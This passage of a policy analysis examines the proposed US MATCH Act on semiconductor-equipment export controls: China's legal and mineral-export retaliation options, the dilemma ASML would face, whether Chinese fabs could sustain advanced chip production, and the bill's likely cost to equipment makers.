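| Malicious entity list | Foreign companies and people that promote or help to implement the measure, and companies they control | Freeze assets, impose fines, deny visas, and ban trade, investment or the supply of data |
| Prohibition order | A named company or person | Forbid compliance, with penalties that include limits on trade, public contracts, data transfers and travel |
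| Lawsuit in a Chinese court | Anyone whose compliance harms a Chinese company or citizen | Order them to stop and to pay compensation |

The translation calls the second tool a "List of Unreliable Entities", but that is the name of an older and separate MOFCOM list.

The Ministry of Justice had used the decree twice by late August, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies: one into Nuctech, which makes security equipment, and one into the retailer JD.com. Its findings in both cases concerned EU demands for information from inside China. *State Council Decree 835*, by the law firm CMS, found no public case of a prohibition order or a listing under the decree, so Beijing has not yet shown how it would punish a company.

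MOFCOM's older *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), which Decree 835 leaves in force, may fit the MATCH Act better. It covers foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with companies in third countries. An American law that stops SMIC from dealing with a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker closely fits that description.

MOFCOM issued its first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, forbidding compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. The order binds Chinese companies, Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

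### If Washington told ASML to stop servicing SMIC

BIS could refuse ASML a licence to service its scanners at SMIC if the June draft becomes law and the Netherlands does not match the controls. ASML employs engineers in China through local subsidiaries, which Chinese law treats as Chinese companies.

SMIC would have to report the restriction to MOFCOM within 30 days under the 2021 rules. MOFCOM could then forbid compliance, as it did for the refineries. ASML's Chinese subsidiary and its foreign engineers in China would break Chinese law if they stopped work because of the US order, and US law if they continued.

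Such an order would not cover ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, which could end the service in practice by withholding parts, software and remote support. A finding under Decree 835 could cover the headquarters too, since it forbids "any" organisation to implement the foreign measure. Debevoise thinks the decree arguably applies outside China, but is unsure what it would require of foreign companies there.

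ASML would then have to choose:

- **If it obeyed Washington**, SMIC could sue it in China for the cost of idle machines and lost wafers. The government could put ASML on the malicious entity list, freeze its Chinese assets and stop it from trading with other Chinese customers. It could also stop executives from entering or leaving the country. Squire Patton Boggs notes that SMIC could sue a foreign company even if the company had no operations in China.
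- **If it obeyed Beijing**, it would face the US penalties for export violations, including the possible loss of its American parts.

ASML would almost certainly obey Washington, since it needs those parts for every scanner it sells.

The company could try to reduce the damage by having its Chinese subsidiary ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with the US order, although CMS found no public example of the ministry granting it. The company could also apply repeatedly for US licences. Squire Patton Boggs recommends applying even when a refusal is likely, because the application is evidence that the company tried to fulfil its contract. ASML would have some chance of getting a licence, since the June draft does not require BIS to refuse servicing licences.

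Quietly letting the service contract expire and citing commercial reasons might not avoid Chinese penalties either. The rules for MOFCOM's older blacklist, *不可靠实体清单规定*, cover foreign companies that break normal market principles by cutting off a Chinese customer, whether or not a foreign law required it. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to consider the April decree before they change after-sales support or maintenance.

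If the Netherlands matched the US controls, ASML would be obeying its own government and would have some legal protection in China. The 2021 rules would be hard to apply, because they concern trade with third countries and the Netherlands would be restricting its own trade. Beijing could still punish ASML under other rules, but it would have more reason to blame the Dutch government.

Lam, Applied Materials and KLA have already faced a similar problem. They withdrew engineers from advanced Chinese plants after the US controls of October 2022, and MOFCOM did not blacklist them in response. Doing so would have deprived other Chinese plants of machines and parts they could still buy. Expelling ASML would likewise extend the effects of the US ban to plants that the bill had spared.

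### How China responded to earlier chip controls

China has usually retaliated against other targets instead, above all buyers of its minerals.

| Foreign measure | Chinese response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, December 2022 | The US kept its controls and extended them a year later |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, mid-2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports from 1 August 2023 | Both governments kept their controls and later extended them |
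| US update, 17 October 2023 | Licences for more kinds of graphite, announced three days later | The US kept its controls |
| US update, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, announced the next day | The US kept its controls; China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| US rule on companies half owned by listed firms, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, announced 9 October 2025 | Both governments suspended their measures for a year |

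Gallium is used in some radar and communications chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produces most of the world's supply of both. Its recorded exports of both metals fell to zero in August 2023, but resumed once MOFCOM began granting licences. The 2024 ban raised prices, although China had exported almost none of either metal directly to the United States that year. Some American buyers could still buy them through other countries.

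In May 2023, China also ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. It cited a cybersecurity review, but many observers regarded the order as retaliation for the American chip controls.

Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. The October rules would have gone further by controlling foreign products with Chinese content. They specifically covered rare earths used to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or the machines that produce them, which could have affected ASML.

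Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to extend their trade truce for a year. The United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies, and China suspended the October rare-earth rules. This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation helping to reverse an export control, though the rare-earth rules may not have been the only reason for the US suspension, because the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and other trade disputes.

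The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, when China's suspended controls could return automatically, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). A week later, MOFCOM was still citing the "important consensus" between the two leaders, which suggests that neither government had abandoned the understanding.

Despite the truce, China continued to retaliate on a smaller scale in 2026. In June, MOFCOM listed ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The Ministry of Finance also barred 46 American companies from Chinese government contracts. MOFCOM said it was responding to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026). Kok's *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (2026) described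 the measures as limited.

In August, after two US agencies imposed restrictions, China tightened reviews of drone exports to the United States and acted against seven American organisations that it accused of helping those agencies or supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. China's commerce ministry called the response "generally restrained" but promised further measures if the US added restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

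### What retaliation might look like

If the MATCH Act becomes law and BIS enforces it, China will very probably retaliate. It answered most of the earlier chip controls within days or weeks, and it now has more legal tools. CSIS also judges that China has the incentive and the means to retaliate.

New mineral restrictions are the most likely serious response. They would hurt the United States and its allies without depriving Chinese chip plants of equipment, and their use in 2025 gave Beijing reason to think they work. Their scale would probably depend on whether the leaders wanted to preserve the truce. A return to the full October 2025 rules would be far more damaging than listing more defence companies, most of which sell little to China.

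Beijing could also single out companies that supported the bill, much as its August measures targeted organisations that had helped US agencies. Micron, which worked on the bill, is an obvious candidate. However, it has already lost part of its Chinese business, so further restrictions would give Beijing less leverage than they did in 2023.

The Netherlands could face retaliation even if it opposed the bill and matched the controls only under pressure. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. China later allowed exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so the episode showed that China can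 disrupt European industry without a lead in advanced technology.

### Whether an act of Congress would provoke less

Beijing might react less strongly to an act of Congress than to a presidential order, because the truce is an agreement between Trump and Xi. Trump would be breaking it if he imposed new controls himself, but he could tell Xi that he had not chosen controls imposed by Congress. Retaliation might also achieve less, since the president cannot trade away a statute as easily as a regulation.

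Chinese statements partly support this view. On 17 November, after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, MOFCOM accused Washington of departing from the two leaders' consensus. It threatened countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither the April statement on the MATCH Act nor the embassy's July remarks mentioned that consensus. But MOFCOM was responding to an existing rule in November, whereas the MATCH Act was only a proposal in April, so the difference in tone may have little to do with Congress.

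China's record gives stronger grounds for doubt. Congress required the Pentagon to publish the list of Chinese military companies that led to the June measures, and it passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security blacklists companies. In August China penalised American organisations for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, and in October MOFCOM again condemned additions to the forced-labour list, as *China firmly opposes US blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026) reported. In both cases US officials acted under a statute, but Beijing did not excuse the administration on the grounds that Congress had written the law.

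Chinese law also doesn't distinguish between branches of a foreign government. The 2021 rules cover foreign "laws and measures", and Decree 835 covers measures by a foreign state regardless of which branch adopted them. Trump would also normally have to sign the NDAA, so he would find it hard to disown the MATCH Act entirely.

The June draft gives Beijing a further reason to press the administration after Congress has voted, because officials would still decide which extra tools to list, which licences to grant and how quickly to extend US rules to foreign machines. China could threaten rare-earth restrictions to influence those decisions. Its June and August measures followed steps by US agencies. If it keeps to that pattern, Beijing might only protest when the president signs the bill and save its main response for the rules that BIS must publish about eight months later.

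## Whether China could keep making advanced chips without foreign tools and service

The MATCH Act's effect would depend on how long Chinese plants could keep making advanced chips after ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped supplying and servicing them. Supporters expect the machines to fail soon. FDD Action says the bill could make Huawei's existing scanners obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the tools in China's most advanced plants would stop working within a year.

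ChinaTalk itself expects the plants to adapt, because Chinese engineers could do most of the maintenance and Chinese companies could make some of the parts. According to Investing.com's *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, analysts at Bernstein, whose view falls in between, think the bill would in effect cap China's advanced capacity.

Neither FDD Action nor ChinaTalk's experts give failure rates to support their dates, and the date in one similar forecast has already passed. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's service and parts licences lapse at the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might be inoperable by 2025. But ASML never left, so nobody has yet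 seen what happens to a Chinese fleet of immersion scanners without it. In November 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a House subcommittee that allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei plants (*Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire, 2025).

### Who would service the machines

ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in mainland China by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018. Shen Bo, who runs its Chinese business, gave these figures in an interview, TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The company also had 12 warehouses and a repair centre in China. Not all of the employees service machines, since ASML also develops software and inspection tools there. Shen said customers often call engineers at two or three in the morning.

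Most of these engineers would not have to leave China. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers there and often use Chinese subcontractors. If the foreign firms withdrew, SMIC could offer the engineers more money to maintain the same machines. BIS would have little power over a Chinese engineer who worked for SMIC and used no American parts or software.

An engineer who changed employers would lose ASML's software updates, remote diagnosis and spare parts, and could no longer call in a specialist. ASML sometimes sends engineers from the Netherlands for particular jobs, which suggests that its Chinese staff can't do everything. One reason, according to a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, is that an immersion scanner moves two wafer stages under the lens with sub-nanometre accuracy, and removing one without factory calibration can ruin an alignment that field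 engineers can't easily restore. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a report that Chinese engineers damaged a DUV machine while trying to copy it and had to ask ASML for help. The report relies on anonymous sources, and taking a machine apart to copy it is harder than maintaining it.

Chinese chip plants have some experience working on equipment without the manufacturer's help. Tom's Hardware reports that they have upgraded older ASML scanners with stages, sensors and optical parts bought on secondary markets. Independent engineers, some formerly lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. But these plants could still turn to ASML for other problems, so their success does not show that independent engineers could run a whole fleet of scanners without it.

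A scanner is more likely to get worse gradually than to fail all at once, though the forecasts of failure tend to treat it as either working or broken. A scanner whose overlay has drifted slightly may still print 28-nanometre chips well enough while ruining 7-nanometre ones, which need multipatterning. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times described the outlook without the original suppliers as "chronic death". If the decline is gradual, advanced production would suffer first, and SMIC would have a strong reason to give it the best engineers and parts.

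### Lasers, lenses and other supplies

Parts would probably be a bigger problem than labour. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) compares foreign suppliers with their Chinese rivals. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay based partly on industry interviews, adds some details about Chinese parts.

| Item | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative |
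|---|---|---|
| 193-nanometre laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% of the market | RSLaser has a prototype for 65- and 90-nanometre-class scanners; Keyi Hongyuan reportedly supplies a laser for a scanner on test at SMIC |
| Projection lens | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | In development |
| Photoresist for immersion scanners | Mainly four Japanese companies | Under 1% of the market |
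| Track (coating and developing) | Tokyo Electron, with 89% of the market in 2022 | Kingsemi has reached the 28-nanometre class and is aiming for 14 |

For machines already in China, the laser matters most because it normally wears out much sooner than a lens. ChinaTalk suggests that RSLaser could replace Cymer and Gigaphoton as a supplier, but Tom's Hardware says RSLaser's prototype is generations behind what a 28-nanometre immersion scanner needs. Keyi Hongyuan's laser may be better, though there are no public figures on its power or lifetime. A Chinese laser would also have to work with ASML's control software, which ASML would have no reason to adapt.

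Plants could buy spare lasers in the eight months before the rules took effect, but they could not count on the stock in ASML's Chinese warehouses, because ASML owns it. ChinaTalk adds that unauthorised suppliers often make parts from leaked designs. The Chinese team that built an EUV prototype got parts through intermediaries that hid the real buyer, but supplying one prototype this way is much easier than supplying a large fleet of machines that runs around the clock.

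Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said that ASML can still service most of its machines in China but is already barred from using American spare parts that fall under export controls, according to Tom's Hardware. The machines have kept running, so ASML must have found other parts for many repairs. SMIC would presumably find that harder without ASML's help.

A shortage of photoresist could stop a plant sooner than a worn laser could, because plants use photoresist constantly and it usually spoils within about a year. The Chinese producer Nata passed a customer's tests in 2020 and expanded its production line, but it has sold little. The chairman of another producer, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of China's core advanced photoresists is five years away. However, the bill might not cut off Japanese photoresist, because it contains no chips, just like the simplest spare parts.

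### How many machines China already has

In his 2023 interview, Shen said that ASML had installed 1,400 "lithography and metrology machines" of all types in China since 1988. News reports sometimes give this as the number of ASML lithography machines in China, but it includes inspection tools and old dry scanners that cannot make advanced chips. Another figure from the same period, 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, was a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 was its target for yearly production worldwide.

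The number of immersion scanners is much smaller. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The estimate seems to cover only immersion machines, because it fits McGuire's figures of 15 to 20 of those a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024, which leaves 50 to 60 for 2023. On these figures, about four-fifths arrived in 2023 and 2024, after the first large US controls and while the Dutch were tightening theirs.

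China probably now has more than 200 immersion scanners. It bought some before 2021, and ASML shipped 131 worldwide in 2025. If at least a fifth of those went to China, the total shipped there since 2021 would be above 200.

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC needs only a small part of this fleet for its most advanced chips. Shen said a scanner can process more than 300 wafers an hour, or about 216,000 a month if it never stops. Suppose that a 7-nanometre wafer has to pass through an immersion scanner 40 times, and that scanners reach half their ideal speed. SMIC would then need about 26 machines to make 70,000 wafers a month:

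70,000 × 40 ÷ 108,000 ≈ 26

The real number could easily be half or double that. Even so, China could in principle keep its advanced logic plants running for years by taking parts, or whole machines, from ordinary plants. The owners would not give them up willingly, so Beijing might have to order it. Engineers would also have to install and recalibrate each scanner they moved without ASML's help. The memory maker CXMT also needs many scanners of its own.

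### How many advanced chips China makes

Estimates of China's advanced logic production differ severalfold. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, modelled SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. American Affairs estimated, based on the scanners SMIC is thought to have obtained, that SMIC's two advanced Shanghai plants could reach about 70,000 wafers a month. Including plants at Hua Hong and Huawei's partners, it expected a national total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026.

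Nikkei's sources gave a far lower figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since a plant with machines for 45,000 wafers a month does not always process that many. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it, and SMIC does not publish its advanced output separately.

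Other companies have added little so far. Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, planned to make a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Commerce Department then ordered American suppliers to stop shipping tools to the group, according to the Reuters report *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*. Huawei's partners are equipping plants in Shenzhen, but American Affairs expected them to struggle to get commercial results even at 14 nanometres in 2026.

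The number of working chips matters more than the number of wafers. American Affairs cites an estimate that 100,000 wafers with 30 working AI chips each would give 3 million chips a year, which treats 100,000 as a yearly total. If plants made that many wafers every month and used them all for AI chips, they would produce 36 million chips a year. But the essay also mentions reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten working Huawei Ascend AI chips from a wafer that holds about 60.

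A standard formula gives a figure between the two:

share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, around twice the rate of TSMC's 5- and 6-nanometre processes. If 60 chips fit on a wafer, each measures roughly 8 square centimetres, and the formula predicts that about 20 of them (33 percent) will work.

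| Defects per cm² | Good phone chips (1 cm²) | Good AI chips (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (about TSMC's level) | 93% | 57% |
| 0.14 (SMIC estimate) | 87% | 33% |
| 0.28 (if SMIC's defects doubled) | 76% | 11% |

The last row shows why poor maintenance could reduce China's output of AI chips well before any scanner stopped working. If defects doubled, SMIC would lose about an eighth of its good phone chips but two-thirds of its good AI chips. Defects already limit SMIC's newest process, N+3, in the same way. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and confirmed that the process works, but it thinks yields would be too low for the much larger chips used in data centres (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). However, KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips also use N+3. Both could be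 true if Huawei accepts a high cost for each working chip.

CXMT works on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that it will reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and about 25,000 behind Micron. That figure covers all its DRAM, of which high-bandwidth memory is a small part, and American Affairs expects most of that part to be older generations. CXMT makes its densest chips by immersion multipatterning, so it depends on ASML as much as SMIC does. CSIS expects that a sudden end to ASML's deliveries or service would reduce output at both CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC.

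### Chinese scanners

China started making its own immersion scanners in 2026, according to Potkin's Reuters report of 28 July, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has taken in teams from the Chinese toolmakers SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

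At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need nine years to match the number China imported between 2021 and 2024, even if each worked as well as ASML's. Aishengna could speed up. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects China to make immersion scanners in volume between about 2028 and 2031, but doubts that it will develop EUV scanners within ten years.

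The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic, mainly because it asks a harder question. It forecasts when a Chinese scanner will be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips, and its estimates centre on 2035. It uses ASML's history in two ways:

- **The industry's pace.** The world's chip industry took 27 to 30 years to get from its first DUV machines to commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. Counting from SMEE's founding in 2002 or its first comparable scanner in 2011, China would get there between 2032 and 2038.
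- **The product's pace.** The project judges that Yuliangsheng's prototype of 2025 was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed 8 more years to build a scanner capable of 7 nanometres, and its customer TSMC needed 11 to use one commercially. China would therefore get there between 2033 and 2036.

UBS likens China's current abilities to ASML's in about 2004. If that is right, the second method gives a later date, between 2037 and 2040.

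Both methods rely on one company's history, and China has some advantages ASML lacked. It knows which designs worked, owns ASML machines it can take apart, and has hired former ASML employees. According to the project, AI could also speed up software, simulation and experiments, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. However, ASML developed its machines with the world's best chipmakers and parts suppliers, which Aishengna cannot do.

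If the MATCH Act cut Chinese chipmakers off from ASML, they might use a Chinese scanner years before it was good enough to compete with ASML's. A company that could still buy from ASML would reject a slow and imprecise machine, but one that could not might use it for the less demanding layers of a chip and save its ASML scanners for the rest. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* quotes Sanne van der Lugt of the LeidenAsiaCentre: "For Chinese customers it may be this or nothing."

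Company announcements are a poor guide to progress. In November SMEE said that over 90 percent of the key components in its front-end scanners were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). American Affairs warns that such percentages depend on how a company defines them, and the rest could include the laser or the lens. SMEE built a 193-nanometre dry scanner in 2011 that never sold widely, and in 2023 one of its shareholders withdrew a claim that SMEE had made a 28-nanometre machine. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* recommends caution about such claims for similar reasons.

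### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies are much stronger in the other main steps. By the end of 2024 AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers, and NAURA reports 3,000. One machine often has several chambers. American Affairs writes that YMTC and CXMT use AMEC's etchers in volume production and that NAURA's tools are central to multipatterning at advanced Chinese plants. ChinaTalk also considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level advanced chips require, but writes that they may be slower and that their makers could not replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines at once.

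McGuire gave Congress a bleaker picture. He said that Chinese toolmakers had only 14 percent of their home market in 2023, and that a plant with only Chinese machines could probably make only 90-nanometre chips. The two accounts are compatible on this point, because a plant is limited by its least capable tool. A Chinese plant could buy nine-tenths of its equipment at home and still need an ASML scanner to make a 7-nanometre chip. The accounts conflict on measurement tools. McGuire says American and allied companies have the whole market for advanced machines, while American Affairs says Chinese ones work well with multipatterning.

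Chinese tools also contain foreign parts. The United States and Japan are the largest suppliers of the subsystems inside chipmaking machines, and McGuire says Japanese companies can sell most of them to Chinese toolmakers without restriction. Every version of the bill would try to stop these sales. AMEC and NAURA might then find it harder to build the machines meant to replace foreign ones.

### What happened when American engineers left

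The closest precedent came in October 2022, when Applied Materials, Lam and KLA stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese plants. YMTC was very vulnerable because about half its equipment was American.

YMTC has kept operating since then. American Affairs reports that it has done so without American tools or service, relying heavily on AMEC and NAURA. It now has an advanced production line that uses only Chinese equipment and reportedly plans a whole plant like it. CXMT, which lost access to American tools in January 2025, has also kept growing. This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese plants cannot keep running without engineers from the companies that made their tools.

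But these companies lost only their American suppliers. Tokyo Electron could still sell them etching and deposition tools, ASML still serviced their scanners, and Chinese toolmakers could still buy Japanese parts. McGuire says that SMIC South, China's most advanced plant, kept expanding and improving its yields with this kind of help. The MATCH Act is meant to cut off all of this help at once. Flash memory also depends more on etching and deposition than on lithography, and Chinese tools are good at the first two but not the third.

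Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker, fared worse, nearly going out of business after the first Trump administration put it on the Entity List in 2018. American Affairs nevertheless names it among the memory makers that would increase production in 2026. At the time of the listing, Jinhua was still starting up, so it had little experience of running its machines alone, and Chinese toolmakers had less to offer. A new plant may therefore be much more vulnerable to a cutoff than an established one, so the bill may be better at preventing expansion than at closing working plants.

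### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML warns that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent observers agree. Van der Lugt thinks US controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

The usual reply is that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency even without export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that this was official policy before the first Trump administration's controls of April 2018. SMEE's founding in 2002 to build Chinese DUV scanners supports the point.

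That history also weakens the reply, because official policy did not make chipmakers buy the machines. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". American Affairs argues that Chinese plants would have kept avoiding inferior domestic tools if they could still buy American ones. After October 2022, YMTC had to use domestic tools, and AMEC and NAURA learned from working in its plant every day. The controls therefore sped up Chinese progress in etching and deposition, mainly by changing what chipmakers were willing to buy.

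The MATCH Act would probably add less to this than the 2022 controls did. Chinese authorities already expect chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, according to IBS Electronics' *China Pushes 50% Domestic Chip Equipment in New Fab Capacity* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. American Affairs describes this as unwritten guidance that officials apply more loosely to advanced plants. Van der Lugt says Chinese companies already doubt that they can rely on Dutch technology. Some of the acceleration that ASML warns about has therefore already happened, and rejecting the bill would not undo it.

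Lithography is the exception. Ordinary Chinese plants can still buy ASML's NXT:1980i and have good reason to prefer it. A countrywide ban would leave Aishengna with almost the whole Chinese market for new immersion scanners, where customers bought 90 machines in one year. More customers would bring Aishengna money and, more importantly, experience with real wafers. But Aishengna is currently limited by what it can build, and the bill would also cut off foreign parts and weaken the plants where it tests its machines.

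Even if the ban greatly sped up China's development of its own scanners, they might not arrive soon enough to save its advanced production. If the ban halved the AI Futures Project's timetable, China would have a commercial 7-nanometre scanner in about 2030 or 2031 instead of 2035. By then, if the bill's supporters are right, SMIC's present scanners would have deteriorated badly. ASML's objection is stronger as a warning about the 2030s, when the United States and its allies could face a Chinese competitor after losing most of their leverage.

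### What would settle the question

No one can test these forecasts unless governments stop the servicing, which the June draft would not require. If ASML did have to leave, several developments would show which forecasts were right.

| What to watch | Sign that the machines are failing | Sign that the plants are adapting |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's large AI chips | Fewer good chips per wafer, even if phone chips hold up | Steady or rising yields |
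| Lasers | Scanners standing idle for lack of replacements | A Chinese laser working in an ASML scanner in normal production |
| ASML's former engineers | Plants taking working scanners apart for parts | Independent firms repairing serious faults |
| Aishengna's scanners | Plants using them only for tests | Repeat orders and use on chips for sale |

The AI Futures Project gives the most weight to the last of these and considers regular use in a Chinese plant far more important than any announced breakthrough. Yields are harder to observe because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes them. Outsiders would have to infer them from how many Ascend chips Huawei sells, their price, and the process used to make them.

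Some experts predict that SMIC's advanced scanners would fail within a year of ASML leaving. If they are right, and ASML had to leave by the June draft's deadline of about August 2027, most of those scanners would be out of use by the autumn of 2028.

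## What the bill would cost the equipment makers

The equipment makers would start losing sales as soon as the new rules took effect, even though Chinese plants might run for years on the machines they already own. ASML is the most obviously exposed, because every version of the bill restricts all its useful immersion scanners. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earn more in China than ASML does, but much of their equipment might stay off the list of restricted machines.

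### What ASML earns in China

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide sales | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion | €44–45 billion |
| Service and upgrades, worldwide | €6.5 billion | €8.2 billion | about €12.2 billion |
| China's share of all sales | 36% | about 29% | about 20% |
| Sales to China | €10.2 billion | about €9.5 billion | about €8.9 billion |

The worldwide totals for 2025 come from the accounts ASML (2026) published with its first-quarter results. The 2026 sales forecast comes from *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a report on the third quarter by the Chinese financial site 金融界. China's spending has fallen by only about an eighth since 2024, but its share of ASML's sales has almost halved because sales to everyone else have grown so fast.

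In October 2025, before Baumgartner introduced the bill, ASML (2025) warned investors that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026. They did at first, and China's share of machine sales dropped from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the next, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). But ASML kept raising its forecast of total sales while still expecting about a fifth to come from China. That fifth was worth €7.2 to €8 billion in April and €8.8 to €9 billion by October. The falling share therefore does little to reduce what the bill could cost.

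ASML's quarterly reports break down only machine sales by region. China's share of those sales in the four quarters of 2025 was 27, 27, 42 and 36 percent, which comes to about €8.1 billion for the year. Subtracting that from ASML's total sales to China of €9.5 billion leaves roughly €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrading machines already there.

虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts China's share for the third quarter of 2026 at 23 percent and its spending at ASML at about €2.7 billion. The site seems to have applied the share to all of ASML's sales. If the 23 percent covers only machine sales, as in earlier quarters, China bought about €1.9 billion worth of machines.

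### Where the $9 billion figure comes from

News reports on the bill often say that ASML could lose up to $9 billion. That figure refers to ASML's total Chinese sales. It comes from an October article in *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch business newspaper, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) summarises. The article contrasts it with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue that people usually cite.

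IO+ gives no assumptions about which machines or plants the bill would affect, but the $9 billion looks like a year of ASML's revenue from China. A fifth of the sales ASML was then forecasting is €8.6 to €9 billion, which is close to that figure if the difference between euros and dollars is ignored. ASML would lose that much only if it also stopped selling dry scanners and supplying Samsung's plant in Xi'an. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned plants and does not name dry scanners, so $9 billion is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

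### What ASML and the banks expect

In April, ASML told investors that its 2026 forecast of €36 to €40 billion allowed for "potential outcomes of ongoing discussions around export controls" (I-Connect007, *ASML Reports €8.8B Net Sales and €2.8B Net Income in Q1 2026*, 2026). That range is weak evidence of what the bill would cost ASML, because even if Congress had passed the bill that month, the 150-day deadline would have left only the last months of 2026 for any loss to show. When ASML (2026) raised the range to €43 to €45 billion in July, its statement no longer mentioned export controls.

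Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion scanners and related services in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 percent, according to AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue because ASML's margins on this business, especially on service, are above its average. The estimate does not include any extra sales to other customers.

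JPMorgan's figures are lower. In April it thought the bill could cut earnings per share by up to 10 percent, according to Parameter. On 30 November it estimated that ASML's 2028 revenue could be about 10 percent below plan, Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) reported. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing advanced machines in China, and about a third of Chinese demand for advanced equipment would disappear.

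The two banks disagree less than they seem to. Bank of America started from 2025, when China provided 29 percent of sales, so it assumed that ASML would lose about half its Chinese business. The same loss from a 20 percent share would give JPMorgan's figure of 10 percent. But JPMorgan's details are harder to reconcile with its total. If China provides a fifth of ASML's revenue, losing a third of the machine sales and half the service there would cut revenue by 7 or 8 percent, so the bank probably made other assumptions that the news report omits.

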